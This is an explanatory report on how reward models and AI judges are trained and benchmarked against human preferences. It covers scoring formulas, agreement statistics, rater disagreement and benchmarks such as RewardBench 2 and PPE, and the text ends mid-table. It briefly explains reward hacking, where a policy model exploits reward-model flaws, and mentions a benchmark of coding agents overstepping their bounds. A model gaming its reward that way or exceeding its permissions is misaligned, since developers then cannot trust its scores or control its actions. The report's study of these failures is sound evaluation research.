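# Benchmarks for how well reward models and AI judges match human preferences

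## What are reward models and AI judges, and how are they tested against people?

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like it. An AI judge, or judge, is a language model that developers prompt or train to rate answers or choose between them, usually in words. Developers use both to train chatbots, choose among draft answers and grade finished systems, because asking people every time is slow and expensive. This report calls both "evaluators" where the difference does not matter. A benchmark for evaluators is a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare an evaluator's verdicts with those of people, or with answers they know to be right.

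Developers need evaluators for questions that have no answer key. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. A program can't look up the answer, as it could for a factual question like "Who is the president of the United States?" Judging tone, tact and clarity is more like comparing the poems, so developers have to learn about these qualities from people.

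### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers. A rater, a person who scores or compares answers, marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that it is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

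Developers ask raters for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues note, and because qualities like politeness rarely have a single correct form. But each comparison carries little information. Lambert points out that the preferred answer may only be the less wrong of the two. Some raters also record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

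To turn wins and losses into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

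Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. Equal scores would give 50%. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own.

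Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a small layer that produces a single number. They run both answers in each pair through the model to get a score for each. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater chose Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the rater chose Zuma, so the loss is much larger when the model confidently favors the answer the rater rejected. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect what raters tend to like.

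The formula implicitly assumes that all raters share the same tastes. Liu and colleagues warn that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores.

### How a judge differs

To use an AI judge, a developer gives a model instructions, the prompt and the answers, then reads its reply. The judge needs no scoring layer and often no extra training. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots that helped make the method popular. Under these instructions, the model must be impartial and weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It must also write a short explanation before giving its verdict in a fixed code for A, B or a tie.

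Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges on medical tasks. They report that judges may favour the first answer of a pair, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from models related to the judge. One common remedy for the bias towards the first answer is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped.

Besides comparing pairs of answers, AI judges in the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed scored single answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria), checked facts against a reference text, or assigned a safety label. This flexibility is a large part of their appeal. A developer who wants a judge to give more weight to brevity can add a line to its instructions, whereas changing what an ordinary reward model favors generally means retraining it on different pairs of answers.

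Reward models and AI judges are closely related. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job for different purposes, since developers use reward models to improve a model and metrics to find out where it needs improving. Gehrmann also counted citations and found that less than 10% were between the two fields, which helps explain why their benchmarks developed separately and often use different terms for the same thing.

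### What evaluators are for

Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, using good examples. They then collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy model, writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy model close to its starting point. Without it, the policy model may learn to produce answers that score highly because of flaws in the reward model rather than because they are better, a failure known as reward hacking.

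Best-of-N selection does not change the policy model. The model writes N answers to one prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the answer that scored 0.7.

Developers also use evaluators in place of human raters to measure how good a system is. Li and colleagues explain that expert rating remains the gold standard in medicine, but its cost limits how large tests can be and how quickly they can be run. An AI judge can grade thousands of clinical summaries or chatbot replies that no panel of doctors would have time to read. A benchmark has to establish whether those grades should be trusted.

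### One preference pair, from prompt to score

A benchmark of this kind consists of prompts, candidate answers, labels and a scoring rule. The South African question could be an item in such a benchmark.

Researchers first take a prompt from a real conversation or write one themselves. They then collect candidate answers, usually from several different models. In this example, the candidates are the Zuma answer and the Ramaphosa answer. Raters then choose the answer they prefer. Suppose four out of five raters choose Ramaphosa. The majority label, the answer that most raters chose, is then "Ramaphosa". The preference share, the fraction of people who prefer that answer, is 0.8 among these five raters, but a sample of five is weak evidence about any larger population.

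The evaluator then takes the test without access to the labels. A reward model receives the prompt with each answer separately and returns scores of 2.0 and 0.5, which count as a vote for Ramaphosa. A judge receives both answers together and writes a verdict, also for Ramaphosa. Both votes match the majority label, so each earns one point. An evaluator that earns 820 points on 1,000 such pairs scores 82%.

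The baseline for that number is 50% on pairs, the score from random guessing. Some benchmarks lower the guessing score by adding wrong answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives four answers for most of its prompts, only one of them right, so guessing gets 25% on those.

The name of the score depends on where the label comes from. When items have a correct answer, the share that an evaluator gets right is its accuracy. For example, one item in RewardBench 2 asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and the correct answer is an acute scalene triangle. When the label records what people preferred, the share of items on which the evaluator's verdict matches the label is its raw agreement. Many papers call both of them accuracy, but the difference matters because a wrong answer about the triangle is a mistake, while disagreement with people about the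 goldfish poems may only reflect a different taste.

### Why 80% agreement can be weak

Raw agreement can make a poor judge look accurate when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose that raters label 80 of 100 answers "safe" and the other 20 "unsafe". A judge that calls every answer safe agrees with them 80% of the time but misses all 20 unsafe answers.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. Let $P_o$ be the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. Then

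$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

To get $P_e$, researchers take each label in turn, multiply the share of items to which the raters gave it by the share to which the judge gave it, and add up the products. For the judge that calls everything safe this gives $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. Three invented judges with the same raw agreement show how far apart the results can lie:

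| Judge | Both say "safe" | Both say "unsafe" | They disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything safe | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Raters and judge each call 88 safe | 78 | 2 | 20 | 80% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Raters and judge each call 50 safe | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Real judges show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the one with the best kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label on 84.9% of items but had a kappa of only 0.511. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.69, which is what one would expect if the judge and the raters each gave the same one of two labels to about four in five items. The average gap was 38.6 points on MT-Bench and 10.2 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, so converting one measure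 into the other requires knowing the dataset. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time but scored 59 out of 100 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa.

Kappa can mislead in the opposite direction too, because it can be low even when raters almost always agree. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three human experts checked the same material and agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067. Nearly all the labels were "correct", so chance agreement was very high and a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa close to zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, has a similar case. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. The test contained too few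 violations of those two types to show whether the judge could find them.

For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures, which seems sensible. It also helps to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five annotators rated the same items, which gives ten pairs and ten values of kappa, and the judge's kappa is reported alongside that range. If experts reach a kappa of only 0.5 with each other, a judge with 0.5 is doing about as well as another expert would.

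### Right answers, human rankings and honest confidence

All these scores count matches, but they don't show which ability a benchmark is testing. There are at least three such abilities, and an evaluator may have one without the others.

An evaluator may be good at picking the right answer, as in the triangle example. Testing this doesn't require human raters once someone has worked out the solution.

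Some tasks, such as judging the goldfish poems, require an evaluator to rank answers as people do. The labels then record people's judgments, and researchers measure how well the evaluator matches them with raw agreement, kappa or, when the evaluator gives scores, a correlation. Correlation and agreement can differ. For example, a judge that scores every answer exactly one point higher than the experts do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. Li and colleagues advise interpreting the two measures separately.

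Evaluators can also be tested on whether they state the right degree of confidence. If an evaluator gives an 82% chance that people prefer one answer, and does so for many pairs, people should prefer that answer in about 82% of them. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is calibration in the strict sense, and its measures include expected calibration error and the Brier score. Counting how often the evaluator's choices match people's cannot reveal it. Multiplying all the scores of the reward model in the earlier example by three leaves every ranking unchanged, along with accuracy, raw agreement and kappa, but the difference of 1.5 becomes 4.5 and the stated probability rises from 82% to 99%. If people split 82 to 18 on such pairs, the original model was calibrated and the new one is badly overconfident. Gehrmann criticises reward model benchmarks, including RewardBench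 2, for reporting accuracy without considering whether the scores are calibrated.

People also use "calibrated" loosely, often meaning only that a judge ranks answers as human raters do. Malik and colleagues use "well-calibrated" in another loose sense, for a reward model that gives similar scores to equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Part of their test checks whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This property is useful, but the check doesn't use data on how often people prefer one answer to another, and a reward model that passes would still pass if all its scores were tripled.

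## What is the right answer when raters disagree?

Raw agreement, kappa and calibration all require human labels, but raters often label the same item differently. To find out how often and why, Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two large datasets of preference pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for *Diverging Preferences* (2025). Previously, only the combined labels had been public. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

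### How often raters disagree

Four raters compared each of the roughly 10,000 pairs of answers in MultiPref. Each rater either declared a tie or chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters per pair scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues derived preferences by subtracting one score from the other, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

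One study counted raters as diverging on a pair of answers when they disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one rater thought the first answer was significantly better and at least one other thought the second was.

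These percentages depend partly on how the raters worked. A pair counts as a disagreement if even one rater dissents, so the percentage tends to rise with the number of raters. If every rater had an 80% chance of choosing answer A, three raters would disagree on 48% of pairs and four would disagree on 59%. Raters who score each answer separately can also create a tie unintentionally, by giving both answers the same score. The gap between 39% and 24% is therefore weak evidence that the HelpSteer2 raters had more similar tastes.

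Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-step scale from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", a disagreement between opposite ends counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so agreement was better than chance but low.

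### What they disagree about

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled the causes in 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The columns below add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
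|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other shows a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
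| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or say that it can't be evaluated | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
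| Errors in the answers | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters as a group tend to favour longer answers, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Disagreements about refusals depend heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes some prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, while the HelpSteer2 sample had no disagreements in which both responses were refusals.

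Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, take these results to mean that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. But the category behind that figure covers mistakes in the chatbots' answers, which one rater may overlook and another may notice but consider minor. Only overlooking the mistake is a rater error. A rater may also click the wrong button on a pair whose answers differ in length, and anyone reading the pair later would probably attribute the disagreement to length. The table is good evidence that taste and ambiguity matter a great deal, but it can't give a precise rate of rater error.

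### Five candidates for the right answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How long do I boil an egg?" Answer A is "Ten minutes." Answer B is 150 words long and gives six minutes for a soft yolk, eight for a medium one and ten for a hard one, with advice on cooling the egg. Ten raters each choose the answer they prefer and score both from 1 to 5. Six assume the user wants a hard-boiled egg, so they choose A and give A a 4 and B a 3. The other four assume the user wants a soft-boiled one, so they choose B and give A a 2 and B a 5.

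The raters also tick every answer that someone could reasonably choose. The six who chose A tick both, since the question doesn't mention the kind of egg, while the four who chose B tick only B. Researchers could build at least five different kinds of label from this item:

| Candidate | Result for the egg item | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable fact | Both answers are correct | A standard that doesn't depend on taste | Any difference that a fact check can't settle |
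| Majority label | A | One clear winner | The size of the minority and the strength of its feelings |
| Mean rating | B, by 3.8 to 3.2 | Strength of feeling | How far raters were divided |
| Preference share | 0.6 for A | The size of each camp | Strength of feeling, and whether the losing answer was acceptable |
| Response set | All ten tick B and six tick A | Which answers people find reasonable | Which of them people like best |

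The cooking times here are fine, so a fact check can't resolve anything the raters cared about. If answer B had said a hard yolk takes sixty minutes, a fact check would have settled the item no matter how many raters missed the mistake, which is why benchmark designers like questions with checkable answers.

The same ten people gave A the majority vote and B the higher mean rating, so whether an evaluator that picks B is marked correct depends on which measure is used. The mean favours B because the four people who wanted a soft egg found A nearly useless, while the six who chose A found B acceptable. That seems a good reason to consider the mean, but it relies on everyone using the scale in the same way. It also hides disagreement, since an average of 3 could come from ten people who all gave 3 or from five who gave 1 and five who gave 5.

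Machine learning researchers often call the majority label a "hard label" and the preference share a "soft label". The share is the natural target for a test of calibration, where an evaluator that gives A a 60% chance of winning is exactly right on this item. Because the raters split six to four, an evaluator that must pick one answer can agree with at most six of them. But the share depends on who the raters are, and ten professional cooks might have split differently.

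A tie option, such as the one in MultiPref, doesn't replace the response set. Raters can call a tie when both answers are equally bad, and a rater who slightly prefers A may still consider B reasonable.

### Noise to remove or information to keep?

Reward model training usually treats dissenting votes as random errors in measuring a shared preference. This is right for some votes, since raters misread instructions, click the wrong button and miss false claims. If five raters each have an independent 80% chance of spotting the correct answer, their majority will be correct 94% of the time. Majority voting works here because there is a correct answer and the raters' mistakes are independent. It fails when raters share a mistake. If a false claim is fluent enough to fool most people, it will fool most of a larger panel too, and the added votes will make the wrong label look more reliable.

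In the egg example, the raters disagree but none of them is mistaken, so adding more raters wouldn't remove the split between A and B. A hundred raters would only measure it more precisely than ten would.

One response is to test evaluators only on clear cases. Although Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement isn't noise, they recommend this for benchmarks of general ability, because disputed items can penalise a chatbot for following a reasonable policy. They trained a reward model to predict the spread of ratings and used it to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, where an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of these, one of the chatbots asked the user what they meant, and it lost five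 times. The sample is small, but WildBench may be unfair to chatbots that ask for clarification.

If researchers removed every disputed pair from MultiPref, however, they would lose 39% of the dataset, including many of the pairs in which the choice depends on length, format or tone. Human judgments are needed most for these qualities. HelpSteer2's original release excluded pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to put them back to study them.

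Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve disagreement between raters. They distinguish annotation errors, which better training, guidelines or interfaces can reduce, from legitimate variation in how people see an ambiguous or subjective item. Language-processing researchers first treated this variation as noise and later as a signal that could improve models. Xu and colleagues argue that it is worth preserving for its own sake because it reflects the plurality of human values. They therefore ask dataset makers to publish each rater's labels, since nobody can recover individual votes from a majority label or a mean.

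Some situations need a single decision. A court has to issue one binding ruling, but it can also record dissenting opinions. Similarly, a benchmark could score evaluators against the majority label and also publish how the raters voted.

Individual votes can be useful even if you don't share Xu and colleagues' view of pluralism. If a benchmark is meant to show how well an evaluator predicts people, the evaluator should predict the split over the egg as well as the winner. If it is meant to show whether an evaluator can recognise working code, disagreement mostly means that some raters were wrong. Among the causes in the table, mistakes that raters overlook are generally a reason to average the votes, while length, format, taste and complexity are generally reasons to keep the split. When a prompt is underspecified, a third option is to rewrite it. If the user had asked for a hard-boiled egg,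 raters might have disagreed much less. Refusals are the hardest to place, because a developer may want the chatbot to follow a policy regardless of what most raters prefer.

Keeping the split lets careless ratings distort the result, a problem that majority voting mostly avoids. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A, but a fifth of the ratings are careless coin flips. The observed share will then be about 66%. The majority label is still A, but the preference share is too close to 50%, and collecting more ratings of the same quality won't correct it. Xu and colleagues concede that telling real disagreement from error remains difficult in practice.

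### An answer can lose and still be acceptable

The majority label and the preference share both start from a choice between answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each answer as acceptable or not and give a brief reason. The study used 107 prompts about contentious matters such as religion, language and work, each with three answers from different language models. Three participants saw each prompt, and they could accept all three answers or none.

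On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Individual participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A benchmark that kept only the winning answer would count the other as a failure.

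The paper's simplest example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rater can prefer one date without thinking the other is wrong. If raters must choose, the data will always show a preferred answer, and Chua and colleagues warn that this format can create the agreement that developers assume they are measuring.

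The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and gives little evidence that they agreed about which ones deserved it. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or about 65%. If each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants were also told that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged them to accept more. Their written reasons are better evidence that they considered their choices. For the Gaza prompt, for instance, participants supported the second answer because it gave realistic options.

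Participants also differed in leniency. Out of three answers per prompt, the strictest accepted 1.33 on average and the most lenient 2.69. Acceptance therefore partly reflects the rater, as does a score on a five-point scale. It also can't replace preference in every use. A developer running best-of-N selection may have several acceptable answers and still want to show the user the one people like most.

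### How forced choice can favour the wrong judge

Forced choice, in which a rater must pick exactly one option, can also lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens. Rating indeterminacy means that an item has more than one reasonable rating. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on context that the rater doesn't know. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), models how a person's opinion turns into a rating.

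The model starts with the options each rater would consistently accept when working carefully, which Guerdan and colleagues call the stable response set. For the egg, 60% of raters accept both A and B, and 40% accept only B.

Now suppose that raters also make errors, and one in ten of those who would accept both answers reads too quickly and overlooks A. The observed response sets are then 54% for both answers and 46% for B alone.

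Finally, the task forces everyone to pick one answer. People who accept only B pick B, but those who accept both have to break the tie somehow. If $s_A$ is the share of raters who accept only A, $s_{AB}$ the share who accept both, and $f$ the chance that a person who accepts both picks A, then

$$P(\text{picks A}) = s_A + f \times s_{AB}.$$

In the egg example everyone who accepted both answers picked A, so $f$ is 1. The share of votes for A is 0.60 without rater error and 0.54 with it. For tasks with any number of options, the same calculation takes the form

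$$O = F(E\,\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ lists the share of raters with each stable response set. The table $E$ gives the chances that error changes one response set into another, and the table $F$ gives the chances that a rater picks each option from a given response set. $O$ contains the observed vote shares. The model simplifies considerably by assuming that all raters have the same chance of error on a given item and break ties in the same way.

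Researchers see only $O$, and can't infer from it which responses each rater accepts. A vote of 60 to 40 could mean that 60% of raters accept only A and 40% accept only B, or that everyone accepts both and 60% lean towards the shorter one. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, even without rater error, researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only when the task has a separate option for each possible set. For the egg, raters would need the options "A", "B" and "either".

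AI judges also have to break ties, and they may do it differently from the raters. Suppose one judge finds both egg answers reasonable, as six of the ten raters do, but picks B because it tends to favor longer answers. A second judge finds only A reasonable, which none of the raters do, and picks A. The majority label is A, so only the second judge is marked correct, even though the first has the same response set as most of the raters.

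Comparing the response sets reverses the result. The share of raters who ticked each answer was 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B. The judge that accepts both assigns 1 to each, so its average squared difference from the raters is $(0.4^2 + 0^2)/2 = 0.08$. For the judge that accepts only A, it is $(0.4^2 + 1^2)/2 = 0.58$, which is much worse. A judge can't score best under this rule just by accepting everything, because it would score worse on items where raters reject one of the answers.

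In simulations for the earlier version, differences in how people and judges broke ties distorted the choice of judge more than rater error did, even when 30% of the human ratings contained an error. The simulations assumed that judges make no such errors, so human mistakes tend to affect all the judges' scores similarly and often leave their order unchanged. Each judge breaks ties in its own way, which can change the order. Rater error still mattered for other purposes, such as estimating what fraction of a chatbot's answers are toxic.

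The final version tests the argument on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, though the typical gap may be much smaller. The earlier version gave a figure of 34%, from five judges on a single task.

That single task shows that which judge looks best can depend on information that forced choice doesn't collect. It used Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The ratings fall into three groups, "very toxic", "toxic", and a group that combines "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody had recorded what share of raters in the last group would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable rating, so Guerdan and colleagues tried several values. With the same human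 ratings each time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the raters' decisions about which comments to allow when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small came closest when it was 30% or more.

The raters' "decisions" in this comparison came from their estimated response sets. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. Someone who thinks the forced choice is the right target could reject the comparison. That position is easier to defend for "Which answer do you prefer?" than for "Is this comment toxic?", because a preference is a fact about the rater, while a toxicity rating is supposed to describe the comment.

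Researchers can fix this fairly easily in new benchmarks by adding an "either" option or letting raters tick every reasonable answer. In the simulations, one rating per item with such an option led to judges as good as those from three ratings without it. For existing forced-choice data, the earlier version recommends comparing a judge with the full split of votes instead of the majority label, but the split alone can't show that people and the judge break ties differently. Asking some of the raters about a sample of the items both with and without such an option would help supply the missing information.

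## Which benchmarks exist, and which domains do they cover?

Most benchmarks for reward models and AI judges avoid disagreement between raters by using items on which one answer is clearly wrong. Only a few use votes from people who were free to prefer either answer. The best-known benchmarks date from 2024 to 2026 and differ most in where their prompts, answers and labels come from.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

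The first benchmark that reward model developers widely adopted was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024. Its 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) traces many of the pairs to older chatbot tests such as MT-Bench. Other pairs compare working code with buggy code, or test whether the evaluator correctly judges when a chatbot should refuse.

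Early benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could do well by picking the more polished answer. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests for this weakness. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), it has about 1,330 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. Both answers have the same style in three of them, the right answer has the more elaborate style in three easy ones, and the wrong answer has it in three hard ones. A reward model that always chose the more elaborate answer would win every easy comparison and lose every hard one. Of the nearly 40 reward models tested, even the best struggled to beat random guessing when style favored the wrong answer.

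*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 49 scenarios, 37 concerning helpfulness and 12 concerning harmlessness. It has about 3,200 English prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The team sorted the prompts by scenario because people want different things from a summary and a short story. Fourteen language models wrote answers, GPT-4 scored each answer on a five-point scale, and the team built more than 18,000 pairs from answers with different scores.

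JudgeBench (2024) is a narrower, harder benchmark that tests whether an evaluator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, combines human votes with checkable answers. RewardBench 2 came out in 2025 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Answers | Labels |
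|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly existing chatbot tests | One chosen, one rejected | From the source datasets, with checks by hand |
| RM-Bench | The same pool as RewardBench | Three right and three wrong, in matching styles | Correctness |
| RMB | Mostly WildChat | 14 models | GPT-4's scores, with a human check of a sample |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge, reasoning, math and coding questions | One right, one wrong | Correctness |
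| PPE, human part | Users of Chatbot Arena | 20 models | The user's vote |
| PPE, correctness part | Five existing tests | 32 per prompt, all from one model | Automatic checks |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unreleased WildChat prompts | 20 models and some human writing | Correctness, by a different method in each domain |

Scores on different benchmarks aren't interchangeable. In *JudgePanel* (2026), the same judge, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 84% on RewardBench, 74% on RM-Bench and 63% on JudgeBench.

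### Correctness and preference

RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and the correctness part of PPE test whether an evaluator recognizes the right answer. The human-preference part of PPE tests whether the evaluator can predict what people choose.

RMB is harder to classify, because its labels are GPT-4's estimates of what people want. Zhou and colleagues asked three annotators to compare a sample of 200 pairs, without allowing ties. GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. An evaluator that copied GPT-4 perfectly would therefore score 100% on RMB while disagreeing with people about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o also ranked first among the 19 evaluators, which may partly reflect tendencies it shares with GPT-4. But RewardBench's labels did no better on helpfulness, matching human choices on 74.8% of pairs.

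PPE's human preference data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of these comparisons at random, so that each of 20 models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and conversations that an automatic filter flagged as potentially harmful, then sampled 16,038 of the remaining comparisons. The votes came from 6,120 people.

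The prompts span more than 121 languages, but unevenly. English accounts for 8,842 pairs, and Chinese, Russian, German, Korean and Japanese for another 4,829. That leaves about 2,400 pairs for more than 115 other languages, or roughly 20 each on average, which is far too few to test an evaluator in most of them.

Predicting these votes is difficult. The best single judge in the 2024 results, GPT-4o, matched 67.7% of them, and the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6%. A dummy evaluator that favors longer answers matched 59.8%, only about eight percentage points below GPT-4o. When the shorter answer had won, the dummy evaluator was right 6.1% of the time and GPT-4o was right 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

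Only one person voted on each pair, so even an ideal evaluator would score below 100%, by an unknown amount. But scores have risen since 2024. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists a version of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 at 79.8% on this part of PPE, 97.8% on RewardBench, 96% on RM-Bench and 89.3% on RMB. The older correctness tests have little room left to separate the best evaluators, while the human votes still have some.

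For PPE's correctness part, Frick and colleagues used five existing tests that a program can grade, covering general knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following. For each of 2,555 prompts, they collected 32 answers from one model. They dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, then drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each remaining prompt. The advantage over writing wrong answers on purpose is that the mistakes are ones models really make and both answers in a pair have a similar style. Malik and colleagues object that developers use the same five tests to measure finished chatbots, so evaluators may have been trained on the questions.

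An evaluator's success on checkable questions seems to be a much weaker guide to how well it predicts human votes than one published comparison suggests. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on PPE's correctness part and 0.89 with scores on its human preference part. But three of the models were deliberately bad, trained on reversed labels, and a few extreme scores can inflate a correlation. Without those three, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 and 0.46. Fourteen models are too few for a precise estimate, and their scores on human votes all lay between 59.5% and 63.5%.

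### How researchers built RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished prompts that real users typed into a chatbot, so evaluators are less likely to have seen them. Each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, except in the Ties domain.

| Domain | Prompts | The right answer | How the researchers made and checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
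| Factuality | 475 | Contains no false claims | Two language models had to agree, with spot checks by people |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as an emoji after every sentence | A program checked the rule, and people checked that obeying it hadn't spoiled the answer |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | The most common result among strong models served as the key, and people checked every item |
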